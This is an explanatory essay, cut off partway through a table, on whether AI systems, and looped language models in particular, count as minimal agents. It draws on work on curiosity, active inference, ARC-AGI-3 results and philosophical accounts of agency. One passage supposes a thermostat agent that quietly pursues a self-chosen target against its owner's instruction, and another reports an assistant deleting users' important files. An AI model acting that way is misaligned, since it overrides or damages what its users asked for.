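In reinforcement learning, "undirected exploration" means random action that ignores what the system has learned. For example, the robot mouse in the maze might take the turn with the highest estimate nine times out of ten and pick a turn at random the tenth time. The random choice is as likely to send it down a corridor it has visited 500 times as down one it has never entered.

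The mouse's task is to find cheese, and it explores at random. The toddler at the cupboard has no task, but she doesn't act at random. Once she knows what noise the first pan makes, she reaches for something else.

Random exploration is easy to program, but it works badly when success takes many steps. Suppose the cheese lies beyond ten junctions with two exits each, and a wrong turn sends the mouse back to the start. If the mouse chooses at random, it will reach the cheese about once in 1,024 attempts, or about once in a million with 20 junctions. *Escherichia coli* can find sugar with random tumbles because it can tell soon after each one whether the sugar is increasing.

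The claim about agency concerns activity without an assigned task. A system that moved at random would have no task, and nothing it knew would guide its movements, but nobody would call it an agent for that reason. The more interesting systems have no task but still explore in a way that depends on what they know.

### Rewards for finding things out

Researchers have tried to build such systems by giving them intrinsic motivation, a drive to act that comes from the activity or the learning itself. The simplest method is to reward prediction error. Suppose that a robot in a playroom tries to predict the next picture from its camera, and that its error e is the share of dots in the picture that it gets wrong. Its reward is then

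r = e

The robot gets no reward for looking at a blank wall, because the wall is easy to predict. When it looks at a box of blocks and predicts 80% of the dots wrong, it gets a reward of 0.8. As it learns how blocks fall, its error and reward drop, and it moves on to something less familiar.

This fails if the room contains a screen showing random dots in ten colours. The robot can guess a dot's colour correctly only one time in ten, so its error stays at 0.9. The screen is therefore more rewarding than the blocks ever were, and the robot will watch it indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

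A better method is to reward learning progress, which means *improvement* in prediction. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, uses a version of this idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber:

r = L(old model, data) − L(new model, data)

L is the prediction error. The old model is the robot's model before an update, and the new model is the one after it. Both have to predict the same data, since otherwise the robot could earn a reward just by turning to something easier. If playing with the blocks lowers the error from 0.8 to 0.5, the robot earns 0.3. The error on the random screen is 0.9 before and after, so the robot earns nothing for watching it, and it earns nothing for watching the wall either. If more play lowers the error only from 0.5 to 0.45, the reward falls to 0.05, and the robot will earn more elsewhere.

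On this account, what a system is curious about depends on what it can already do. Csaky notes that a person living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. He also subtracts a penalty for observing, acting, computing and storing memories, so an experiment with a reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.35 wouldn't be worth doing. A weakness of rewarding learning progress is that it favours activities with quick results. A robot that made no progress on the violin in its first month would get no reward during that time and would probably give up.

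Empowerment is a different kind of intrinsic reward. It measures how much a system can affect what it observes next:

E = max I(A; O), taken over all ways of choosing actions

A is the action, O is the later observation, and I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits you learn about the observation by knowing the action. If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Suppose the robot can take one step in any of four directions or stay where it is. In the middle of the floor it can bring about five results, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the steps run into walls and leave it where it was, so it can bring about only three results, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The random screen adds nothing, because it shows the same mixture of dots whatever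 the robot does.

Empowerment rewards having options, whether or not the system uses them. A robot rewarded only for empowerment would go to the middle of the floor, where it has the most options, and stay there. Empowerment alone is therefore a poor model of a toddler, but it may capture the pleasure infants seem to take in having an effect, which learning progress leaves out. Three-month-olds who have learned to move a mobile by kicking will kick at it again several days later, when there is much less to find out.

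Csaky predicts that learning progress and control usually increase together, because it is easier to control what one understands. But an astronomer can predict an eclipse without being able to affect it, and someone using a light switch has complete control over the lamp but learns nothing after the first few presses. His paper, a research agenda, lists results that would count against his hypothesis, such as better prediction without any gain in control on important tasks.

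### Active inference

A designer who adds a reward for curiosity to a reward for some task has to decide how much each should count. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain the brain, puts both into one quantity. An active inference agent has beliefs about the state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. It chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, G:

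G = −(expected preference) − (expected information gain)

The theory represents preferences as probabilities, so the agent assigns a high probability in advance to observations it wants. The expected preference is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the observations the agent expects. The expected information gain is how much the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state of the world. Both are measured in bits, so the agent can trade one against the other.

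In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), illustrate this with a small maze. One side has cheese and the other has an electric shock, but the agent doesn't know which side has which. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it is trapped there. The agent looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan to visit the cue and then collect the cheese.

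Suppose cheese counts as +2 bits of preference, a shock as −2 and the cue as 0. Only the differences between these values matter here. Going left has an even chance of either result, so its expected preference is 0, and in the agent's model it yields no information, so G is 0. The cue also has an expected preference of 0, but it settles a question with two equally likely answers, which is worth 1 bit. Its G is therefore −1, and the agent visits the cue. It would still do so if the cue came with an unpleasant buzz worth −0.5, because G would be −0.5. If the buzz were worse than −1, the agent would pick a side without visiting the cue.

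The theory is elegant, but the designer still has to set how strongly the agent prefers cheese, and doubling that preference has much the same effect as halving the value of information.

Wilson and colleagues want to use the theory to detect agency in AI systems. They require that a system's actions come from its beliefs and desires and follow rationally from them, and that an observer be able to trace the actions back to them. They borrow a method from psychiatry called computational phenotyping, in which researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and find which of the model's settings explain the symptoms. They measure agency by empowerment, which they calculate from what the agent believes its actions will do.

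At the start of the maze, left and right offer the same gamble, so the agent has two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it goes left or right, it can no longer change anything, and its empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue, it can then choose between cheese, a shock and another look at the cue, which raises its empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these levels intermediate, low and high agency. They conclude that exploring increased the agent's control although nobody had rewarded it for gaining control.

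The maze shows why finding things out is useful, but treating these numbers as degrees of agency is a problem. The same agent goes from intermediate to high agency in one move, so the measure seems to describe its situation more than the agent itself. A woman in a prison cell has little control over what happens next, but she is no less an agent than her guard. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish what an agent could do from what it will do given its preferences. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere, but only one option fits what she wants. If the measure counts only what an agent will do given its preferences, the agent that loves cheese has no empowerment, because it always makes the same choice.

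The results also depend on how the researchers describe the maze. In a standard software version, the agent observes its own position as well as the cheese or shock, so every action has a different result and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues built a simpler maze for this reason, and suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. Similarly, an agent that went right and found cheese would have learned where the cheese was. This counts as no information only because their model treats both sides as a single hidden state.

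The researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand, so they could read them directly. Nobody can do that with a language model, which has no table of beliefs and preferences. It would be easier to look for the maze behaviour in a language model, using something like the file test based on the apes and the tubes.

### Whether curiosity is only another goal

On Butlin's account, a robot that learns through rewards for learning progress has learning progress as its goal. Its designer chose that goal beforehand, so one could object that the robot never explores without a task, because its task is to find new things, just as the mouse's task is to find cheese.

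The objection is right about the robot's general goal, but it would apply to the toddler too, since evolution presumably gave her a taste for novelty. The designer also left much of the robot's behavior open. If we put one copy of the robot in a room with blocks and another in a room with a piano, they will soon be doing different things, which neither the designer nor the robot could have listed in advance. Copies of the mouse would look for cheese in either room. Like the robot, someone walking through a strange city may start with only a general goal, to enjoy herself, and decide to climb a tower when she sees it.

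It matters more whether a goal found in this way can outlast the curiosity that led to it. Suppose the robot discovers that blocks stack and starts on a tower of six. If its only reward is learning progress, it will abandon the tower when its predictions stop improving, even with one block left to place. A child may insist on finishing, and cry if somebody knocks the tower over. To behave more like the child, the robot would have to adopt the tower as a goal and keep adjusting its actions until the tower stood. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others have built simple systems along these lines, which they call autotelic. These systems choose their own goals, partly according to how quickly they are getting better at reaching each one, and then pursue them.

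Such a system meets the weaker version of the requirement but not the strong version, because it always has at least the general goal of learning. The evidence doesn't clearly show that infants meet the strong version either.

### What boredom adds

Curiosity draws a system toward something that looks interesting, while boredom drives it away from what it is doing, even when it has found nothing better to do. It isn't obvious that a system with one needs the other.

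Suppose the robot's progress with the blocks has slowed to 0.01 an hour, and it has never opened the drawer on the other side of the room. If its program values untried activities at zero, the robot will go on stacking blocks, because 0.01 is still more than zero. A simple boredom rule would solve this by making the robot switch to any other activity when progress stays below 0.05 for an hour, so it would eventually open the drawer.

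An engineer could get the same result without boredom by making the robot optimistic. If every untried activity starts with an estimated reward of 0.3, the robot will try the drawer as soon as the reward from the blocks falls below that. But if the drawer is empty, its estimate drops to zero and the robot never looks again, even if somebody fills the drawer the next day. The boredom rule keeps sending the robot back to things it had given up on. The engineer could instead let old estimates rise again over time, but then the robot's interest in everything else would grow the longer it did one thing, which is much like boredom.

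People do some things out of boredom that curiosity doesn't explain well. In 2014, psychologists at the University of Virginia and Harvard left adults alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. The participants had already felt the shock and had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Even so, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed the button at least once. They had little left to learn about the shock, and most of them presumably did so because it was something to do.

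A machine could have this mechanism without feeling anything, since the rule needs only a counter and a threshold. The mechanism would give it some control over which goals it keeps. Even the courier who works for anyone becomes a little more independent if she can get tired of the job. Most companies would not want an AI system to give up its assigned tasks in this way, which may be one reason developers have focused more on curiosity.

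### Games without instructions

The best-known test of whether AI systems can find out what to do is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed the first level of a game to be easier. At least two out of ten ordinary people had finished each game.

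The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

S = (min(1.15, h / a))²

Here a is the player's number of actions, and h is the number a typical successful human needed. If the human needed 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and the test stops there. Later levels count for more.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Models often mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

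The foundation tests models in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it selects from one move to the next. The other uses a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The table combines ARC Prize's own results with scores from the standard set-up that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the three newer models.

| Model | Month of result (2026) | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
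|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the columns suggests that exploring depends heavily on remembering one's earlier reasoning. Even a very clever player will explore badly if she has to work out again at every move why she pressed the last key.

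The results also suggest that solving a given problem and finding out what the problem is are partly separate skills. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles with worked examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small only 2.6%. ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula exaggerates the difference because it heavily penalizes slow players, but it probably does not account for the whole gap.

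Practice on similar games may account for some of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when Claude Opus 5's score jumped to 30.2% in July, the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

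Models also seem to explore differently from people. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played 25 of the games, and compared their successful games with those of language models in specially built harnesses. Of the actions meant at least partly to gather information, 40.6% of the humans' and 10.7% of the models' were taken without a hypothesis, just to see what would happen. One person, for example, said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them. A further 35.5% of the models' actions mixed several purposes, so the real difference may be smaller. Both groups tested specific hypotheses about half the time.

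When players had not worked out the aim of a level, the models had at least one candidate aim on 79 of 83 recorded occasions, but the people on only 36 of 57. So people quite often kept playing without any idea of what they were trying to achieve. Part of this difference may come from reporting, since a model writes its guesses down and a person may not say them aloud. Liu and colleagues also relied on a language model for much of the classification, though they checked samples by hand. Even so, playing without a candidate aim is the closest thing in the results to activity that comes before a goal, and it is more common in people.

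High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can discover a specific aim that nobody has told it, but not that it would look for one unasked, because the standard prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The human players were also told to try to win. To test the weaker version properly, an experimenter could remove the sentence about winning and use a game that has no winning state, only objects that do surprising things when the player touches them. A system that explores only to win would have no reason to keep playing, while a curious one should try the objects, lose interest in those it has understood, and perhaps start building something.

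## Whether a language model in a continuous loop is a minimal agent

The games in ARC-AGI-3 end when the player wins or runs out of moves. A model in a continuous loop has no such end point, because a program keeps calling it for as long as the computer runs, even when no one has sent it a message. People who think such a system is already a minimal agent believe the loop supplies what a model lacks on its own.

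### How the loop works

A typical loop has six steps:

1. A timer starts a cycle, say once a minute.
2. The program collects new observations, such as a sensor reading or an email. It puts them into a prompt along with a standing instruction, a list of tools and notes from earlier cycles.
3. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call in a fixed format. Doing nothing can be one of the options.
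4. The program checks that it may run the tool, and runs it.
5. The program stores the result, together with any note the model has written for later cycles.
6. The program waits for the timer, and the cycle repeats.

The model's weights don't change during the loop, so anything that carries over from one cycle to the next is either in the stored text or in the world.

Researchers built this loop in stages. ReAct, a method from 2022, had a model write a thought, request an action such as a web search, read the result, and repeat. If the search found nothing useful, the model could try different words. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, the written reasoning let the model revise its plan, while the actions connected the plan to the outside world. Reflexion added a critique of each failed attempt, which the model read before trying again. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft,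 proposed its own next tasks and saved the programs that worked in a library of skills.

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards popularised the idea of running a language model in a loop when he released AutoGPT in March 2023. A user typed in a role and a few goals, and GPT-4 wrote a plan, criticised it and chose a command. The program normally asked the user to approve each command, but in "continuous mode" it carried on without asking. It often repeated the same steps without making progress. In a blog post that June, Lilian Weng of OpenAI described an agent as a language model with planning, memory and tools. *What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI* calls her post perhaps the first proper summary of the idea.

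A loop that runs for days soon stores more text than fits in a prompt, so the program has to choose what the model reads. Park and colleagues dealt with this in Smallville, the simulated town where a resident planned a Valentine's Day party. Their program gives every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each term ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a heating system's heater has just stopped working, and the prompt has room for only one of two notes. A note from three weeks ago about a loose plug scores 0.1 for recency, 0.9 for importance and 0.8 for relevance, for a total of 1.8. A note from a minute ago recording a normal reading scores 1, 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 1.5. The program therefore picks the note about the plug.

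By 2026, some products ran continuously. *AIs and Humans with Agency*, by the mathematician David Mumford (2026), describes OpenClaw, a personal assistant that answers its user's email and arranges meetings with little or no supervision. It was usually helpful, but it sometimes deleted important files or answered an email in the wrong tone, so some users bought a separate laptop for it. Most other agents still start when someone or something gives them a task and stop when they finish it.

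### A room at 20 degrees

Suppose the standing instruction is "Keep the room at 20 degrees." The model gets a thermometer reading every minute. It can switch either of two heaters on or off, message the owner, write a note or do nothing. At six in the evening the reading is 17, so the model switches on the first heater and notes that the room should warm by about 1 degree every ten minutes. At ten past six the reading is still 17. Because the note is in the prompt, the model can work out that the room should have reached 18, so it switches on the second heater.

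So far the system has done no more than the improved thermostat, whose engineer wrote a rule for a broken heater. Then someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer, and the reading jumps from 17 to 20 in a minute, much too fast for a heater. A capable model may well notice this, leave the heater on and ask the owner to check the thermometer, although nobody wrote a rule about lamps. Tomasello thinks agency evolved for situations that nothing had prepared the animal for, and this is a small example.

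### What survives when a part changes

The system has a goal at least in Soares's behavioural sense, since it keeps bringing the room back to 20 degrees despite obstacles. To find out where that goal is, an engineer could change one part at a time and watch the room's temperature. This is a thought experiment, but most of the results are fairly predictable from how the parts work.

The engineer first deletes the instruction. The old notes mention 20 degrees many times, so the model will probably infer what the system is for and carry on. If the engineer also removes the target from the notes, the model might ask the owner what to do, do nothing, or heat the room to about 20 anyway because its training text describes that as comfortable. Changing the instruction to 12 degrees is a clearer test, because hardly anyone finds that temperature comfortable. If the room settles at 12, the target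 came from the prompt, not the model.

Next, the engineer restores the instruction and replaces the model with one from another company. The new model gets the same instruction and notes, so the goal stays the same and the room stays at 20. If the agent was the model, a different agent now runs the heating, but if it was the whole system, the same agent has a new part. Its character may still have changed, since one model might message the owner about every odd reading while another hardly ever does.

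The goal would be lost if the replacement model had learned only to predict text. Such a model might continue the prompt with an imaginary conversation about heating bills. The sentence "Keep the room at 20 degrees" provides a target, but it works as a goal only because further training has encoded in the model's weights a general tendency to do what its prompt asks.

Finally, the engineer puts the original model back and erases the notes. The goal survives again because the instruction is still there. But the system no longer has a record that the first heater is broken, so it switches that heater on and wastes another ten minutes finding out. If the program erased the notes after every cycle, the model could never tell how long a heater had been on, and the system would be little better than an ordinary thermostat. The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a similar example in *The Talking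 of the Bot with Itself*. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but no anger remains if someone deletes the insult from the prompt, whereas a person can forget an insult and still be in a bad mood.

The result would be different if the system had acquired a goal of its own, because erasing its notes would destroy that goal. For example, it might have detected over the winter that the owner opens the window whenever the room is above 18 degrees at night, and made a note to aim for 17 after 11 p.m.

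### Five dimensions of agency

A plain yes or no may be too coarse an answer to whether such a system is an agent. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency along five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness.* At the minimal level, a system seeks out or maintains some state in many situations and despite disturbances, so treating it as having a goal helps to predict it. At the high level, it represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead there, as the robot mouse with a map did.
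- *Autonomy.* At the minimal level, a system can start behaving without someone else activating it. At the high level, it also relies largely on what it has learned and can develop goals that its designer did not give it. Cats do this.
- *Efficacy.* A system has no efficacy if it only gives information to a person, who then acts. It has low efficacy if it acts in a virtual world or under human supervision, and high efficacy if it acts on the physical world without help.
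- *Planning.* At the minimal level, a system has learned to do things that are useful only because of what they make possible later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- *Intentionality.* This means acting for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does so if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

In the table, D marks a score that Dung gives. The other scores come from applying his definitions to cases he does not score. The looped model is the one that heats the room.

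| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | Bare model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal (D) | Minimal (D) | High |
| Autonomy | Minimal | At least minimal (D) | None (D) | Minimal |
| Efficacy | High, but for one task | At least minimal (D) | None (D) | High if unsupervised |
| Planning | None | None | None or little | Some hours, with notes |
| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear | Unclear |

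Dung would call one system more agentic than another without qualification only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on some. The looped model probably meets this condition when compared with either the bare model or the bacterium.

Dung sets a very low threshold for agency, since minimal goal-directedness is enough. A thermostat meets it, and so does a language model without a loop, to which he attributes the goal of predicting text accurately. On his account, a language model is already a minimal agent before it is put in a loop, and the loop gives it a way to start acting and to affect the world.

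Efficacy is the oddest of the five dimensions because it depends so much on what a system is connected to. The looped model's score would drop if the owner started supervising it, even if nothing inside it changed. A thermostat would score higher than people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, and Dung accepts that these people have diminished agency on this dimension.

### The case that the loop is enough

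In a loop, a model can act without a new request, work toward the same target for months and find out a minute later whether its last action helped. If a bare model is not an agent because it lacks these abilities, that reason does not apply to a model in a loop.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues persuasively that the loop can supply initiative even though a programmer set its timer. Unlike a thermostat's threshold, which directly produces behaviour and so settles in advance whether, when and how the device will act, the timer only starts an evaluation. The timer in the heating system starts 1,440 cycles a day. If the model switches a heater in 20 of them, the timer doesn't explain which 20. Similarly, a woman whose body clock wakes her at seven still decides what to do with her morning.

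The rest of the case is that agency depends on function rather than material. If a system pursues a target, detects that it is failing and tries something else, it should not matter that one part of it predicts text and another is a file of notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on much the same idea when they attributed desires to a resident of Smallville. Dung argues that a theory that excluded machines from the start would implausibly imply that even a machine that worked and behaved just like a human was not an agent.

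He is right about that machine, but a looped model does not work just like a human, so its defenders still have to show that it has the functions that matter. (Barandiaran and colleagues would add that this system has nothing to lose if the room gets cold.)

### Whether the same agent lasts from one cycle to the next

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built from language models have an identity crisis. Before we can say that an agent reasons or pursues goals, we must be able to distinguish it from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognise it in another session and describe it without contradiction. Perrier and Bennett think four features of language models make this difficult:

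- *They are stateless.* The model keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- *They are stochastic.* The same prompt can produce different outputs. At a reading of 19.8 degrees, the model might switch the heater on in one cycle and leave it off in an identical one.
- *They are sensitive to wording.* "Keep the room at 20 degrees" and "The room should be 20 degrees" might lead to different behaviour.
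- *They deal with the world only through language.* The model never senses cold. It receives the characters "17.0".

Perrier and Bennett think a language model remains stateless even when its prompt includes earlier text. In their view, any appearance of a lasting agent depends on how someone selects, shortens or rearranges that text.

The charge of statelessness applies to the model but not to the loop, whose state consists of its instruction, its notes and the heater settings. Every cycle can change that state. Perrier and Bennett themselves say that corporations, which have no bodies, keep their identity through stable institutions such as the law. Files and fixed procedures could preserve a loop's identity in the same way.

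Randomness is also less of a problem than it seems, because feedback corrects many of the errors it causes. If the model chooses wrongly in 2% of cycles, each wrong choice lets the room drift by about a tenth of a degree before the next cycle, and the chance that it chooses wrongly in both of any two given consecutive cycles is 1 in 2,500. The room therefore stays close to 20 degrees even if the model's text varies a good deal.

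But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and errors that come from wording often are not. Suppose the model writes "Heating finished", meaning only that the room has reached its target. The program puts this note into every later prompt, and the model leaves the heaters off all night, so the loop repeats the error instead of correcting it. Perrier and Bennett's worry is most convincing here, because a person in that room would feel cold whatever her notes said, whereas the model has only one more line of text to set against the misleading note.

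The number of agents is also unclear, because thousands of loops can use the same model at once. If the model were the agent, a single agent would be trying to keep one room at 20 degrees and another at 15. It makes more sense to count one agent per loop and tell them apart by their instructions and memories. If an engineer copied the whole system into a second building, there would be two agents with the same past, and their notes would start to differ at the next reading.

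Perrier and Bennett do not oppose using these systems, but they want developers to measure how stable each one is before, during and after deployment. Such measurements would distinguish a loop that kept its target through a year of reworded prompts from one that lost it overnight. Their objection is therefore a good reason to doubt particular loops, but not to rule out all of them.

### Control outside the model

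*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* accepts that a looped model can produce goal-oriented behaviour, but argues that much of the control lies in the program around the model. The program determines which tools exist, what counts as success, when to stop, how to recover from errors and what to remember. The paper compares this division to Descartes' separation of mind and body, though it makes no claim about minds. In the heating system, the model cannot check the thermometer more than once a minute, and the program can respond to the model's uncertainty about a reading only if the model puts it into words. In a brain, by contrast, the systems that control action have continuous access to signals about confidence, arousal and the state of the body.

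Because of this division, small changes to the program can greatly change what the system does. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra did much better when the program preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves as well as its notes. As the paper points out, a poor program can hide a model's abilities, which makes them hard to judge.

A defender can answer that the program is part of the agent. A woman's cortex does not control when she gets sleepy, but she is still an agent. The parts of a looped model are much more loosely connected than the parts of a brain. This may well limit what the system can do, but it is less clear why it should stop the whole system from being an agent. The paper treats the division between model and program as a design decision that lets developers check the model's work with reliable tools.

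Engineers can also shift control from the program to the model. They could let the model set the time of the next cycle, so that it waited half an hour on a mild night but only ten seconds after an odd reading. This would weaken the objection that a programmer set the timer. They could also let the model choose which notes to keep. Permissions would probably stay outside the model, but an employee's permissions also come from someone else.

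The objection is stronger against a system in which the program does nearly everything. If ordinary code compares the temperature reading with 20 degrees and calls the model only to write messages to the owner, that code keeps the room warm, and adding the model does not make the system more of an agent than a thermostat.

Buckner agrees that a pure language model is not an agent, but thinks it could be a useful component of one. He compares its role to inner speech. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought children talk to themselves partly to guide their actions. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying her shoes uses the words to remember the next step and keep her attention on the goal. The notes in the heating system serve a similar purpose. Buckner doubts that longer prompts alone will make a model stable in the way a person is, but he is more hopeful about adding separate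 modules for faculties such as memory and imagination.

### Goals that come from the system's own history

The heating system runs for months without human help, but *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that an agent needs a further kind of autonomy. The agent's actions must be authentic, meaning they reflect what that individual has experienced and learned.

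In their model, the history an agent can draw on, its possible behaviours and its environment always influence its actions and goals, which change all three in turn. Every autonomous system starts with goals from its designer or from evolution, but an agent can form new ones while pursuing them. A capuchin monkey, for example, learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone to get food, and may then try to crack any object it comes across. A single-celled organism is not an agent in this sense, because its response to light seems to depend on its species and not on its individual past. The model therefore excludes bacteria, which Dung's account includes.

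Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil find the pieces of an artificial agent in two systems from 2023. Coscientist, built by Boiko and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and run them on real laboratory equipment. It can affect the physical world, but it has a fixed set of tools and its memory resets after each experiment. The residents of Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, can't affect the physical world, but they remember what happens to them and act on it later. When Sam Moore meets Latoya Williams, he stores the conversation and treats her as an acquaintance the next time. Residents who accept an invitation to a party change their plans for the day. Park and colleagues do not claim that the residents are genuine agents, but Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call them that within their simulated world. They suggest combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's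 tools, and letting the system learn or write new tools.

A defender of the loop can accept this requirement. The system that detected the open windows and set a target of 17 degrees at night seems to meet it, since the new goal came from its own record of one particular owner. The monkey's interest in cracking things open grew out of its search for food, so rejecting the system because its new goal only serves an older one, keeping the owner comfortable, would mean rejecting the monkey too.

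But the owner asked for 20 degrees, so a system that aims for 17 without telling her is disobeying her, even if she sleeps better. A good assistant would ask her first. The more strictly developers keep a system to its instructions, the less able it is to form the kind of goals that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. They recognise this and ask whether society would be better off with systems that can run on their own but do not form such goals.

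### Five elements of an agent

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* does not require an agent to choose its own goals. It requires five elements, each of which must be present at least in part:

- *Standing intent:* commitments that last beyond the present moment.
- *Situated perception:* information about the situation the system is in.
- *Appraisal:* a judgement of how much the situation matters, given those commitments.
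- *Constrained selection:* a choice among permitted behaviours, which include asking and waiting.
- *Feedback with revision:* outcomes that change how the system behaves later.

Appraisal is the hardest element to establish. It must use something beyond the current input, such as lasting memory or a prediction of what an action would cause. It must also weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. A thermostat fails because it only compares a reading with a set temperature. A chatbot without lasting memory also fails, even if it refuses harmful requests, because it judges each request only by the conversation so far. The paper counts a chat assistant with memory and tools as a minimal agent, and the assistant's scores differ from the chatbot's only on appraisal.

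By this standard, a loop alone is not enough. If the prompt tells the model to switch the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, and the model does exactly that, it is working as a thermostat. Now suppose the reading falls to 18 at three in the morning, the only working heater is noisy, and the model waits until six because the owner is asleep. Both systems could use the same loop and model, but only the second could be said to appraise its situation, because it weighed the cold against the noise.

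The definition is hard to apply to language models. It excludes content that a program merely retrieves into the input, but an ordinary looped model gets all its memories that way. If none of these memories count, the assistant's memory does not help it qualify, and if some do, the definition must specify more clearly which ones. A model could still qualify by predicting what its actions will cause, and prediction may be the better test. The paper reports no experiments, so its scores illustrate how the definition works and do not measure any particular product's performance.

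### What Mumford thinks is missing

Mumford thinks that a language model needs much more than a loop and some tools to be an agent. He points out that agency takes about 20 years to develop in humans. At four or five, children begin to understand that other people have their own beliefs and desires, and to remember particular events from their own past. Complex planning comes later, as connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain mature. He compares a language model to the back of the brain, which processes sensory input and models the surroundings, and says it lacks a counterpart to the frontal lobes. It also has no senses of its own, and its training text describes so many real and imaginary worlds that he doubts it understands what "the real world" means.

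One of Mumford's examples is an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. When an employee asked for a cube of tungsten as a joke, Claude bought a supply of cubes and lost money when they did not sell. Someone who had worked in that office for a few weeks would probably have recognised the joke. Mumford therefore wants AI systems to start as apprentices, learn about their co-workers' jobs and personalities, and remember their own mistakes.

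Mumford proposes one language model with many "heads", each trained to plan and act in a particular workplace, and names the design after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. He doubts that deep learning is the right way to choose a sequence of actions, and suggests adapting a method from Yann LeCun's team in which one network reduces camera images to the few factors that matter for movement, and another predicts how an action will change them. The system then looks for the most efficient sequence of actions that leads from the present scene to the desired one. Social skills would be harder to train, because a system cannot learn them by playing against itself, as it can with chess. The novel is the closest thing he can find to a simulation of social life.

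Mumford's doubts about planning already look too strong, since language models now complete long proofs and software projects that require a good deal of it. He is more convincing about social understanding, but a minimal agent may not need that. Tomasello calls a lizard an agent because it hunts flexibly, even though lizards don't learn through apprenticeship. Mumford's standard fits a colleague better than a minimal agent, although the heating system would need some of the social understanding he describes as soon as two people in the room wanted different temperatures.

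## What looped language models do when they are given no task

The heating system has a standing instruction, so it cannot show whether a looped model would do anything without one. Several researchers have tested this by removing the task and leaving the loop running. A model would be more like the toddler at the cupboard than a tool that sits idle until someone uses it if it found something to do, kept at it through setbacks and moved on once it had learned enough.

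### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) ran each of six models in a loop three times, for ten cycles each time. He told the models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a private note, and the program called it again with that note and its earlier history. The model could store and search memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly but did not start conversations. It could not run code.

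Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model invented a project and worked on it systematically. In four, it ran experiments on itself. In the other seven, it reflected philosophically on its own nature. The last two columns of the table give ratings that Szeider collected after the tenth cycle.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophical reflection | Rating of its own runs | Rating of Claude Sonnet 4's runs |
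|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
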